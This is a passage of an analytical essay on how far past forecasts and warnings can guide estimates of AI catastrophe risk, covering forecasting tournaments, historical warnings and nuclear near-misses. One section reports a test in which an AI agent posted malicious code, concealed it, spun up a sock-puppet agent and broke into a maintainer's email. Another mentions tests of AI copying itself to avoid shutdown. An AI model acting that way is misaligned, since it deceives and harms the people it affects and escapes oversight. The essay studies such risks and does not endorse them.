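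The hit rate depends on the grader's strictness as well as on the forecaster. Kurzweil has claimed 86 percent accuracy, while Luu found 7 percent when checking the same list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's admirers cited for the higher figure. Futurists who write for the public are also a poor stand-in for AI researchers who forecast progress in their own field.

### Forecasts that came too late

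On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech. Soon afterward, he realized that if a neutron striking a nucleus released two neutrons, and each of those struck another nucleus, the reaction would keep itself going. The first nuclear reactor ran nine years later, and the first atomic bombs exploded in 1945.

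Rutherford had a good reason for his view, because the experiments he knew of used far more energy to bombard nuclei than they released. But an expert who correctly assesses every method he knows can still misjudge what is possible. Even Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction until after other scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938.

Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. In 1997 an astrophysicist told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at the board game Go. A computer beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

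All of these cases were hand-picked, as Scott Alexander admitted about Rutherford's remark, which is famous only because he was wrong so soon. Rutherford's mistake shows that a leading expert's dismissal doesn't settle the matter, but it doesn't show how often such dismissals fail. Simon's forecast is likewise a single counterexample and doesn't show how often forecasts like his fail.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

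Forecasters who state probabilities before the outcome is known avoid this problem, because nobody can select the cases afterward. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The questions covered AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as many smaller developments whose outcomes would be known within a few years.

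The participants first made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, read each other's reasons and revised their answers over several months. The institute paid for accuracy and persuasive explanations. It could not wait until 2100 to pay for the long-range answers, so it also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest.

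The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall medians, and its later analysis of AI gives the last row of the table. Extinction here includes any fall in the human population below 5,000.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
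| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The AI experts' median estimate was about four times the superforecasters' for AI killing a tenth of humanity, and about eight times for AI killing everyone. Many teams thought extinction would be hard to cause because an AI would have little reason to hunt down people on remote islands or in uncontacted tribes. This argument does not apply to human disempowerment, which the tournament's questions did not cover.

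Teams with low estimates also argued from past forecasts, writing that AI enthusiasts had erred toward extreme optimism, and some named Kurzweil. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many of his colleagues suspected the recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

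Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think participants more likely looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and did so more freely when no outcome could soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

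The experts were not typical of their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The briefing material on AI also listed several earlier estimates of about 5 percent, which may have influenced the answers. Participants who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower risks, which supports the lower figures. But the superforecasters did better at this because they predicted one another's answers well, and they are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together.

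### How the short-range forecasts turned out

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a check of the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were by then known. Four of them concerned AI's scores on tests. Three of the tests were MATH, which consists of problems from school competitions; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, which has questions about long passages of text. The fourth question asked when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. An AI did so in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

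| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Someone who had considered the two groups equally credible on the subject should have raised her confidence in the experts from 50 to 79 percent based on the olympiad result alone. The other three results also favor the experts, but they aren't independent, because the same advances in language models drove all of them.

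The same forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in clean energy. For the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, the superforecasters' median was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Making every forecast less optimistic about technology would have improved the hydrogen forecasts but made the AI forecasts worse.

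Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in both were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. This weighs against Luu's diagnosis of the futurists, since Kurzweil's method was also to extend a trend. But the forecasts covered only two or three years, and little changed on many of the questions.

The institute also found almost no link between short-range accuracy and views on long-range risk, for AI or any other threat. The superforecasters' larger misses on AI are therefore not a good reason to adopt the experts' estimate of 3 percent, nor are their earlier successes in geopolitics a good reason to adopt their own estimate of 0.38 percent. It is also unclear whether skill at forecasting very rare events can be measured at all.

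### Mathematics in late 2026

The institute has since set up a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. One of its early questions was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2040. Both experts and superforecasters put the chance by 2030 at about 20 percent.

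In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed it. In sixteen months, AI had gone from winning a gold medal in a high-school contest to helping solve the best-known problem in mathematics.

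The panel's forecasts could still score well. The Clay Institute recognizes a solution only when at least two years have passed since publication, so it cannot recognize either of these solutions before the fall of 2028. Mayland had read the rules and gave a 2 percent chance for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. His 2027 figure will be an excellent forecast of the official decision, even though AI solved the problems in 2026. Forecasters' scores depend partly on such details, so a forecaster can have a good record without understanding how fast AI is improving.

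The panel had already raised its expectations in spring 2026, before these results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, over nine months, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, on a ten-point scale. The survey also asked for the length of the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a new model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

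### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

Expecting slow progress does not seem to be the only reason the superforecasters were calm. A smaller study in April and May 2023 suggests that results like these would not bring them close to the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried, all of them experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other effective altruists had suggested the worried participants. The two sides spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls, and by the end each could summarize the other's arguments well.

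At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.1 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or the collapse of civilization. The median worrier gave 25 percent. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. Yet the two groups nearly agreed about capability. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worriers 88 percent, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100.

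Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, those worried about AI catastrophe gave a median answer of 2045, and the skeptics gave 2450. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worriers started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and said that demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more.

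Over a longer period, the gap nearly closed. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worriers 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. Some skeptics found their own estimates worryingly high. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, and more about when AI would cause harm than when powerful AI would arrive.

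The participants also searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and narrow the gap between the groups' views. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, and most questions about AI's near-term abilities and economic effects to close even less.

### Capability, economic effect and harm

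The skeptic treats three claims as one: that AI will become capable quickly, that it will change the economy quickly, and that it will probably do enormous harm. The record of forecasts is much more relevant to some of these claims than to others.

Simon and Good were far too optimistic about AI's capabilities, but forecasts made in the 2020s have mostly been right or too cautious. For example, in a survey organized by the AI Digest, 421 people, most of them recruited through its newsletter and social media, forecast how AI would develop in 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every task better than humans would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. If people who worry about AI also tend to exaggerate its abilities, this group should have overestimated its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*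 reports that their median forecast was almost exactly right on a set of very hard mathematics problems (40 percent against an actual 40.7), too low on a cybersecurity test (62 against 82), and too high on one programming test (88 against 80.9).

The record on economic effects is more mixed. Robotaxis spread much more slowly than their makers promised, which is a fair reason to doubt that AI will replace most workers soon after it becomes able to. But even the forecasters in the AI Digest survey, who were more excited about AI than almost anyone, underestimated sales. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion.

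The record contains almost no evidence about the probability of harm. Forecasts of extinction or disempowerment can't yet be checked, except against the fact that neither has happened so far. Forecasts of AI capability bear on the risk only when combined with estimates of how likely disaster is once powerful AI exists and how much a later arrival would help people prepare.

Discounting forecasts for hype can lower a near-term estimate of extinction from AI, but by itself it may have little effect on the estimate for the century. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50 percent chance that AI able to overpower humanity will exist within fifteen years, and a 20 percent chance that it would then kill everyone. Her estimate of extinction from such an AI is 10 percent. A skeptic who cites Simon and fusion might persuade her to halve the chance of arrival, which lowers the estimate to 5 percent. But if she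 thinks the technology has a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and would be just as dangerous then, her estimate for the century is 18 percent, and a delay of twenty years hardly changes it. To lower that figure, the skeptic has to argue that the extra time would make AI safer, or that the 20 percent was too high.

The same reasoning limits what people worried about AI catastrophe can claim from the superforecasters' mistakes. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent, although the follow-up question did not specify that AI had to be the cause. By their own answers, rapid progress should therefore raise the superforecasters' estimate about fourfold. That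 would still be half the experts' original estimate, because the superforecasters also think a very capable AI would probably not kill everyone. Mathematical achievements by AI, such as winning an olympiad medal or proving the Riemann hypothesis, do not test that belief.

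## Warnings of disaster that proved right

History contains correct warnings that nobody acted on, as well as the many failed warnings that skeptics of AI catastrophe can cite. In some cases, experts identified a danger early, but governments and companies let it grow for decades. People who worry about AI cite these cases as readily as skeptics cite William Miller or the fear of novels.

### Lead, asbestos and tobacco

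In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead in gasoline stopped engines from knocking. Physicians already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, five men who worked with the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey became delirious and died, and dozens of others fell ill. The next year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead from exhaust would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public noticed. A federal committee found no good reason for a ban and recommended more research, most of which the industry paid for over the next forty years.

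The United States began phasing out leaded gasoline in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country where drivers could buy it, ended sales in 2021. In 2022 Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated that lead from exhaust had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points per person, or 824 million points in total.

The delay over asbestos was even longer. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, and a medical inspector who put the dust under a microscope saw jagged, glass-like particles. In 1906 a French inspector reported about fifty deaths among workers at one textile mill. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. The Netherlands banned it in 1993, and a Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965, when scientists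 had good but incomplete evidence that asbestos caused cancer, would have spared the country about 34,000 victims and 19 billion euros.

In 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States reported that lung-cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. Cigarette companies soon began paying scientists to dispute the link. Smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century, more than either world war.

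In all three cases the harm built up slowly, and companies stood to lose money if people believed the warning. But each danger had early victims whom doctors could examine and count.

### New Orleans

A sudden disaster gives people less chance to learn from early victims. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* describes Ivor van Heerden, who became deputy director of Louisiana State University's hurricane center in 1998 and began modeling storm surges around New Orleans. He concluded that the city's levees were nowhere near adequate for a hurricane as powerful as Katrina. In July 2004, officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary storm that flooded the city and killed more than 60,000 people. They were still working on the resulting plans when Katrina struck in August 2005. It flooded about 80 percent of New Orleans, killed well over a thousand people along the Gulf Coast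 and did about $125 billion in damage. The federal government afterward built defenses around the city at a cost of about $14.5 billion.

New Orleans had not flooded on this scale within the memory of the people in charge, so using the city's recent history as a reference class would have given a base rate of zero. Van Heerden's model of the water and the levees was a better guide to the risk.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

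The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of cases like these. The first appeared in 2001 with 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added 20 more, including one on leaded gasoline. The first volume's editors chose cases in which people had ignored sound warnings, so the collection can't show how often warnings are sound. They asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

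For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm or an overreaction. Many came from skeptics' lists, such as ACSH's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Only four cases qualified as a "regulatory false positive", which required that authorities had taken measures against the suspected risk and that later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 to 95 percent, that the risk did not exist.

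| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No authority took measures | 11 | Autism and the measles vaccine |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were food irradiation, a corn disease in 1971 and a swine flu in 1976. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between", but this is largely because of how they define them. The claim that the measles vaccine causes autism was false, yet it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but an estimate of how often alarms are false should include it. If every alarm that didn't lead to regulation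 and every undecided case were false, the total number of false alarms would be 47 of the 88.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the criteria in an earlier version of the study could label a risk "real" when nobody had shown any harm. The list gives him some support. It counts the flavoring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American regulators class it as generally safe. It also counts Love Canal as real, while Kuran and Sunstein reached the opposite verdict.

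Even if all 88 cases were classified correctly, they would not show how often warnings are true, because the list included only warnings that someone had called false. The review does show that people who compile lists of needless scares often include real dangers. This list included acid rain, radon and secondhand smoke, all of which are harmful.

### Which warnings come true

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a fairer sample: 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had collected in the 1970s, before the evidence on many of them was in. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared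 amid other health scares were less reliable, while the amount of hype made no difference.

A success rate of 58 percent is much higher than one would guess from the Pessimists Archive, but it applies only to health warnings prominent enough to cause a national controversy. Mazur's signs also have exceptions. Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in 1962, was a writer, not a scientist at a research institution, and her book came out amid other scares, yet she was right about the damage to wildlife.

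Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy proposed a longer set of tests in their book *Warnings* (2017). Clarke was a White House counterterrorism chief who had warned about al Qaeda before the September 11 attacks. They call an expert whose sound warning is ignored a Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Besides van Heerden, their examples include Harry Markopolos, who went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times with mathematical evidence that Bernie Madoff was running a fraud.

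Clarke told Big Think that the person giving the warning matters most. A Cassandra is a recognized expert who works from data, has typically never predicted a disaster before, and feels personally responsible for sounding the alarm. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke also says that such people show their data to other experts and ask them to find a mistake. Clarke and Eddy count it in a warning's favor if its critics reject it without faulting the data, or if someone is paying them. The remaining tests concern the decision-makers and the danger itself. Garber (2017), in *Warnings*, counts 24 factors in all, which Clarke and Eddy want analysts to weigh by judgment instead of by formula.

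Many of these factors explain why people ignore a warning, not whether it is true. Clarke says, for example, that people easily dismiss a disaster that has never happened before, which is true, but imaginary disasters also have no precedent. Clarke and Eddy also began with warnings that they already knew to be right. A reader who commented on Clarke's article in The Pennsylvania Gazette pointed out that someone who predicted a severe downturn for every major city in the world would be right about a few of them and should still be ignored. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) makes a similar complaint about the book's chapter on the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008, noting that thousands of equally competent people put out warnings about companies. The reviewer, a professional investor, also applied the tests to the warnings about Madoff and found that he would have given them fairly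 low priority.

One of the book's own warnings, about sea level, can already be compared with measurements. Clarke, relying on the climate scientist James Hansen, who meets most of the tests, said that the sea could rise 6 to 9 meters by 2050 or 2075. It now rises by about 4 or 5 millimeters a year, which would add only about 10 centimeters by 2050. The tests may identify warnings that deserve attention, but they can't show that a particular warning is right.

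### The preparedness paradox

If people act on a warning in time, the disaster doesn't happen and the warning looks like a false alarm. This is known as the preparedness paradox, and it makes past warnings hard to score.

The year 2000 computer bug is the usual example. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent at least $300 billion on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Clarke and Eddy themselves count it among the failed warnings. The fault was real, however. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a child with Down syndrome. But Italy and South Korea spent much less than the United States and also had little trouble. They benefited from software that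 American companies had already fixed, but this still suggests that the most frightening forecasts were exaggerated.

The evidence is better for the warning about the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy it. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. Skeptics later called this warning a false alarm too, but it is one of the 28 cases that Hansen and Tickner judged to be real. Scientists have since measured the gases declining and the ozone starting to recover. In a NASA simulation of a world without the agreement, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

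In 1898 the chemist William Crookes told a scientific meeting in Bristol that the world was running out of new land for wheat and would eventually use up Chile's nitrate, then the main source of nitrogen fertilizer. He expected a wheat shortage within about thirty years unless chemists learned to make fertilizer from the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber found a way in 1909, and synthetic fertilizer now helps feed roughly half of humanity. Crookes was right that the farming methods of his day could not keep up with demand. It is less clear that his speech led to the solution, because rising demand for fertilizer and explosives gave chemists good reasons to work on the problem anyway.

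Looking at places that took no precautions can often show whether a disaster was prevented or imaginary, as with the swine flu of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and one died. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, so the base rate supported the alarm. President Gerald Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the program because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease. The flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter, so American vaccinations can't explain its absence.

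Other signs of a real danger include a small failure of the predicted kind, like the one in Sheffield; a cause that scientists can measure, as with ozone; and harm that returns when people stop taking precautions, as measles does when vaccination rates fall. Anyone who says a warning prevented a disaster should be able to point to at least one of these. Otherwise any failed prophet could make the same claim, as Dorothy Martin did when she reported that her group's goodness had saved the world from the flood. It is much harder to say whether warnings prevented a nuclear war, because every nuclear power had heard them.

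### Counting all four outcomes

Scott Alexander's comparison of needless panics with ignored dangers leaves out part of the record. A complete count has four cells, filled in below with invented numbers for 1,000 new technologies and substances.

| | Serious harm | No serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Nobody warned | 40 | 660 | 700 |

Skeptics take their examples from the 240 warnings that came to nothing, while people who worry about AI take theirs from the 60 that came true and sometimes from the 40 harms that surprised everyone. Both sides could find many accurate examples this way, but neither set would show how seriously to take the next warning.

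In this example, 20 percent of warnings come true, but warnings differ in quality. Suppose 60 of the 300 came from specialists with relevant data, and 36 of those came true, compared with 24 of the other 240. A specialist warning then has a 60 percent chance of coming true, and any other warning has a 10 percent chance. The useful figure for someone who hears a new warning is the share of similar warnings that have come true. Because of the preparedness paradox, that share understates how often such warnings are about real dangers. If people had prevented the harm in 12 of the 24 specialist warnings that seemed to fail, 48 of the 60, or 80 percent, would have been about real dangers.

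This share doesn't carry over directly to AI, because it also depends on how common serious harm is. In the example, a tenth of the technologies and substances did serious harm. Specialists warned about 36 percent of the harmful ones and 2.7 percent of the harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 13.5. Two people who trust warnings about AI to that degree can still disagree widely about the risk. After such a warning, someone who started with a 0.1 percent chance of extinction from AI should raise it to only about 1.3 percent, while someone who started with the 4.5 percent that Laplace's rule gave for twenty dangerous technologies should raise it to 39 percent.

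### Hinton and Christiano in November 2026

Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano warned about AI in a recent series of lectures in Toronto. Christiano helped invent training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he later headed the US government's AI Safety Institute. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he means human disempowerment, in which AI systems with their own goals run the world and people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would also die. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview released the following week, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

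Hinton and Christiano easily pass Clarke's test of expertise, but strictly speaking they fail his test of never having predicted a disaster before. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as saying in 2024 that he thought the existential threat was above 50 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have given much the same account in 2016. The second test is meant to exclude people who predict a new disaster every year, and Christiano has kept to one. Still, a view that a person held before most of the evidence existed may not depend much on the evidence. The view deserves credit if the person used it to predict things that other people didn't expect.

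The data Christiano cited are harder to judge. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he described a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and supported the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. Christiano also cited the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

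This evidence shows that AI is becoming very capable and that an agent may deceive people to finish a task. It doesn't provide a probability of takeover, so Christiano has to extrapolate from his data. Henderson did the same when he correctly inferred from heavily exposed refinery workers that small amounts of lead would harm the public, but scientists were wrong when they inferred from rats that saccharin causes cancer in people.

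Clarke and Eddy's test for critics gives a mixed result. Many critics of the AI warnings argue in detail, which makes the people giving the warnings less like Cassandras. The psychologist Steven Pinker and Alexander exchanged open letters in the fall of 2026, and Pinker continued the argument in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. They agreed that even a 20 percent chance called for a serious plan. Money is involved on both sides. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) says that industry insiders are promoting attacks on people who warn about AI, but grants that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings.

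Christiano's warning is hard to dismiss as marketing, because he wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. That includes OpenAI, whose foundation's board he recently joined. He admits that few people share this view.

These warnings do much better on the tests than Miller's prophecy or the fear of radio dramas. They do worse than van Heerden's warning, because he could calculate how high the water would rise, and nobody can yet calculate the chance of an AI takeover. The experts who expected swine flu in 1976 would also have passed most of the tests.

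Part of Christiano's forecast will soon be testable. He gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. Suppose a reader finds him as credible as a skeptic who says 2 percent. If the year passes with no slowdown and no superintelligence, she should lower her confidence in Christiano from 50 to 40 percent. If development does slow down, his forecast no longer applies, and people may argue for years about whether the delay prevented a disaster.

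No warning of human extinction has ever proved right. Lead, asbestos, tobacco and Katrina all left survivors who could count the victims, work out what had gone wrong and protect other people. These cases are good evidence that governments and companies can ignore a well-founded warning of mass death, but they can't show what share of extinction warnings are well founded.

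## Surviving nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies

People have been able to destroy much of civilization since the Cold War, but so far they haven't. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), an article on nuclear strategy, describes how many people at the start of the nuclear age expected a terrible war soon unless governments banned the bomb or put it under international control. Governments did neither, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Skeptics of AI catastrophe infer that humanity can manage a very dangerous technology, even with rival governments and fallible leaders, and they expect it to manage AI too.

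The argument from nuclear survival works only if 81 years without a nuclear war is long enough to show that the risk was low. It also requires that something more dependable than luck prevented war, and that the same thing would work on AI.

### The arithmetic of 81 years

If each year since 1945 is a trial, there have been 81 trials without nuclear use in war. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of use in the next year at 1/83, or about 1.2 percent. After *n* years without use, the rule gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) of going *m* more years without it. The chance of another century without use is therefore 82/182, or 45 percent, which leaves a 55 percent chance of use. A fixed risk of 1.2 percent a year would give 70 percent. The rule gives a lower figure because each further year without use would lower its estimate of the annual risk. The Jeffreys prior gives about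 a 0.6 percent chance of use in the next year and 33 percent over the century.

This count leaves out 1945, when the United States dropped two atomic bombs within a month of first testing one. With that year included, there is one occurrence in 82 trials, and Laplace's rule gives a 2.4 percent probability for the next year. A skeptic can reasonably object that no other country had the bomb in 1945, so nobody could retaliate.

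The table shows how probable such a long peace would be at different levels of risk:

| Chance of nuclear use each year | Chance of 81 years without it | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

At 95 percent confidence, the record rules out only yearly chances of nuclear use above about 3.6 percent, and a chance just below that limit would still make nuclear use almost certain within a century. The record is also weak evidence about which lower chance is right. Someone who began by thinking 0.1 percent and 1 percent equally likely should now be only about two-thirds confident in 0.1 percent.

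All these figures assume that the chance is the same every year, which is clearly false. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler 2016) reports that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "between one in three and even". If he was right, those two weeks carried as much risk as 33 to 57 years at 1.2 percent a year. Stigler allows that Kennedy may have been too pessimistic. But if most of the danger came in a few crises, the number of quiet years between them is a poor measure of that danger, and the risk in the coming decades depends on how many such crises there will be.

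A single small nuclear bomb used on a battlefield would end the record of non-use without ending civilization, so nuclear use is more likely than a catastrophe. Published estimates differ partly for this reason. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines history, expert opinion and forecasts, and puts the yearly chance at about 1.1 percent for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between the US and Russia. The first figure is close to the estimate from Laplace's rule, but both rely partly on the same history.

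In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability of a worse outcome, in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5 percent among 110 experts and 1 percent among 41 superforecasters, or roughly 0.26 and 0.05 percent a year. They also converted earlier surveys into yearly rates. Eleven nuclear experts surveyed in 1997 gave the equivalent of 0.68 percent a year for the use of nuclear weapons in combat. In 2005, 79 security experts gave the equivalent of 2.2 percent a year for a nuclear attack within the next decade. No attack occurred in that decade, but the experts' own estimates implied that this was the most likely result.

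Some scholars object to such numbers altogether. OUPblog's *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us* argues that nobody can have the knowledge needed to estimate the risk, and that trying to do so encourages overconfidence. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, replies in effect that the range of possible failure rates is so wide that even an order-of-magnitude estimate might improve the debate. If the objection succeeds, it also counts against the skeptic, who has to claim that the risk was low.

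### 1962, 1983 and 1995

In late October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a nuclear-armed Soviet submarine, B-59, to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow that it would do this, but nobody had told the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky. Unable to reach his superiors, he thought that war might already have started and, as another man on board recalled, talked of attacking. Three senior officers had to agree before B-59 could fire a nuclear torpedo. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to wait for orders, and the submarine surfaced. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the London think tank Chatham House, describes this incident and 12 others.

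On October 27 an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights made it hard for the pilot to navigate by the stars. Soviet fighters chased it for 300 miles. The Americans sent two fighters armed with nuclear missiles to escort it home, and each pilot could physically fire his missiles on his own. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later asked Kennedy whether the Soviets might not easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

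On the night of September 25, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors, who would have had eight to ten minutes to retaliate. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he noticed that the system could not detect any missile trails. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting toward the satellite may have caused the error.

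In January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia a month earlier, but the message apparently never reached the radar operators. The rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine, and within minutes the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear launch was in front of President Boris Yeltsin. He talked with a general by phone until they could see that the rocket would land outside Russia.

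### Safeguards or luck

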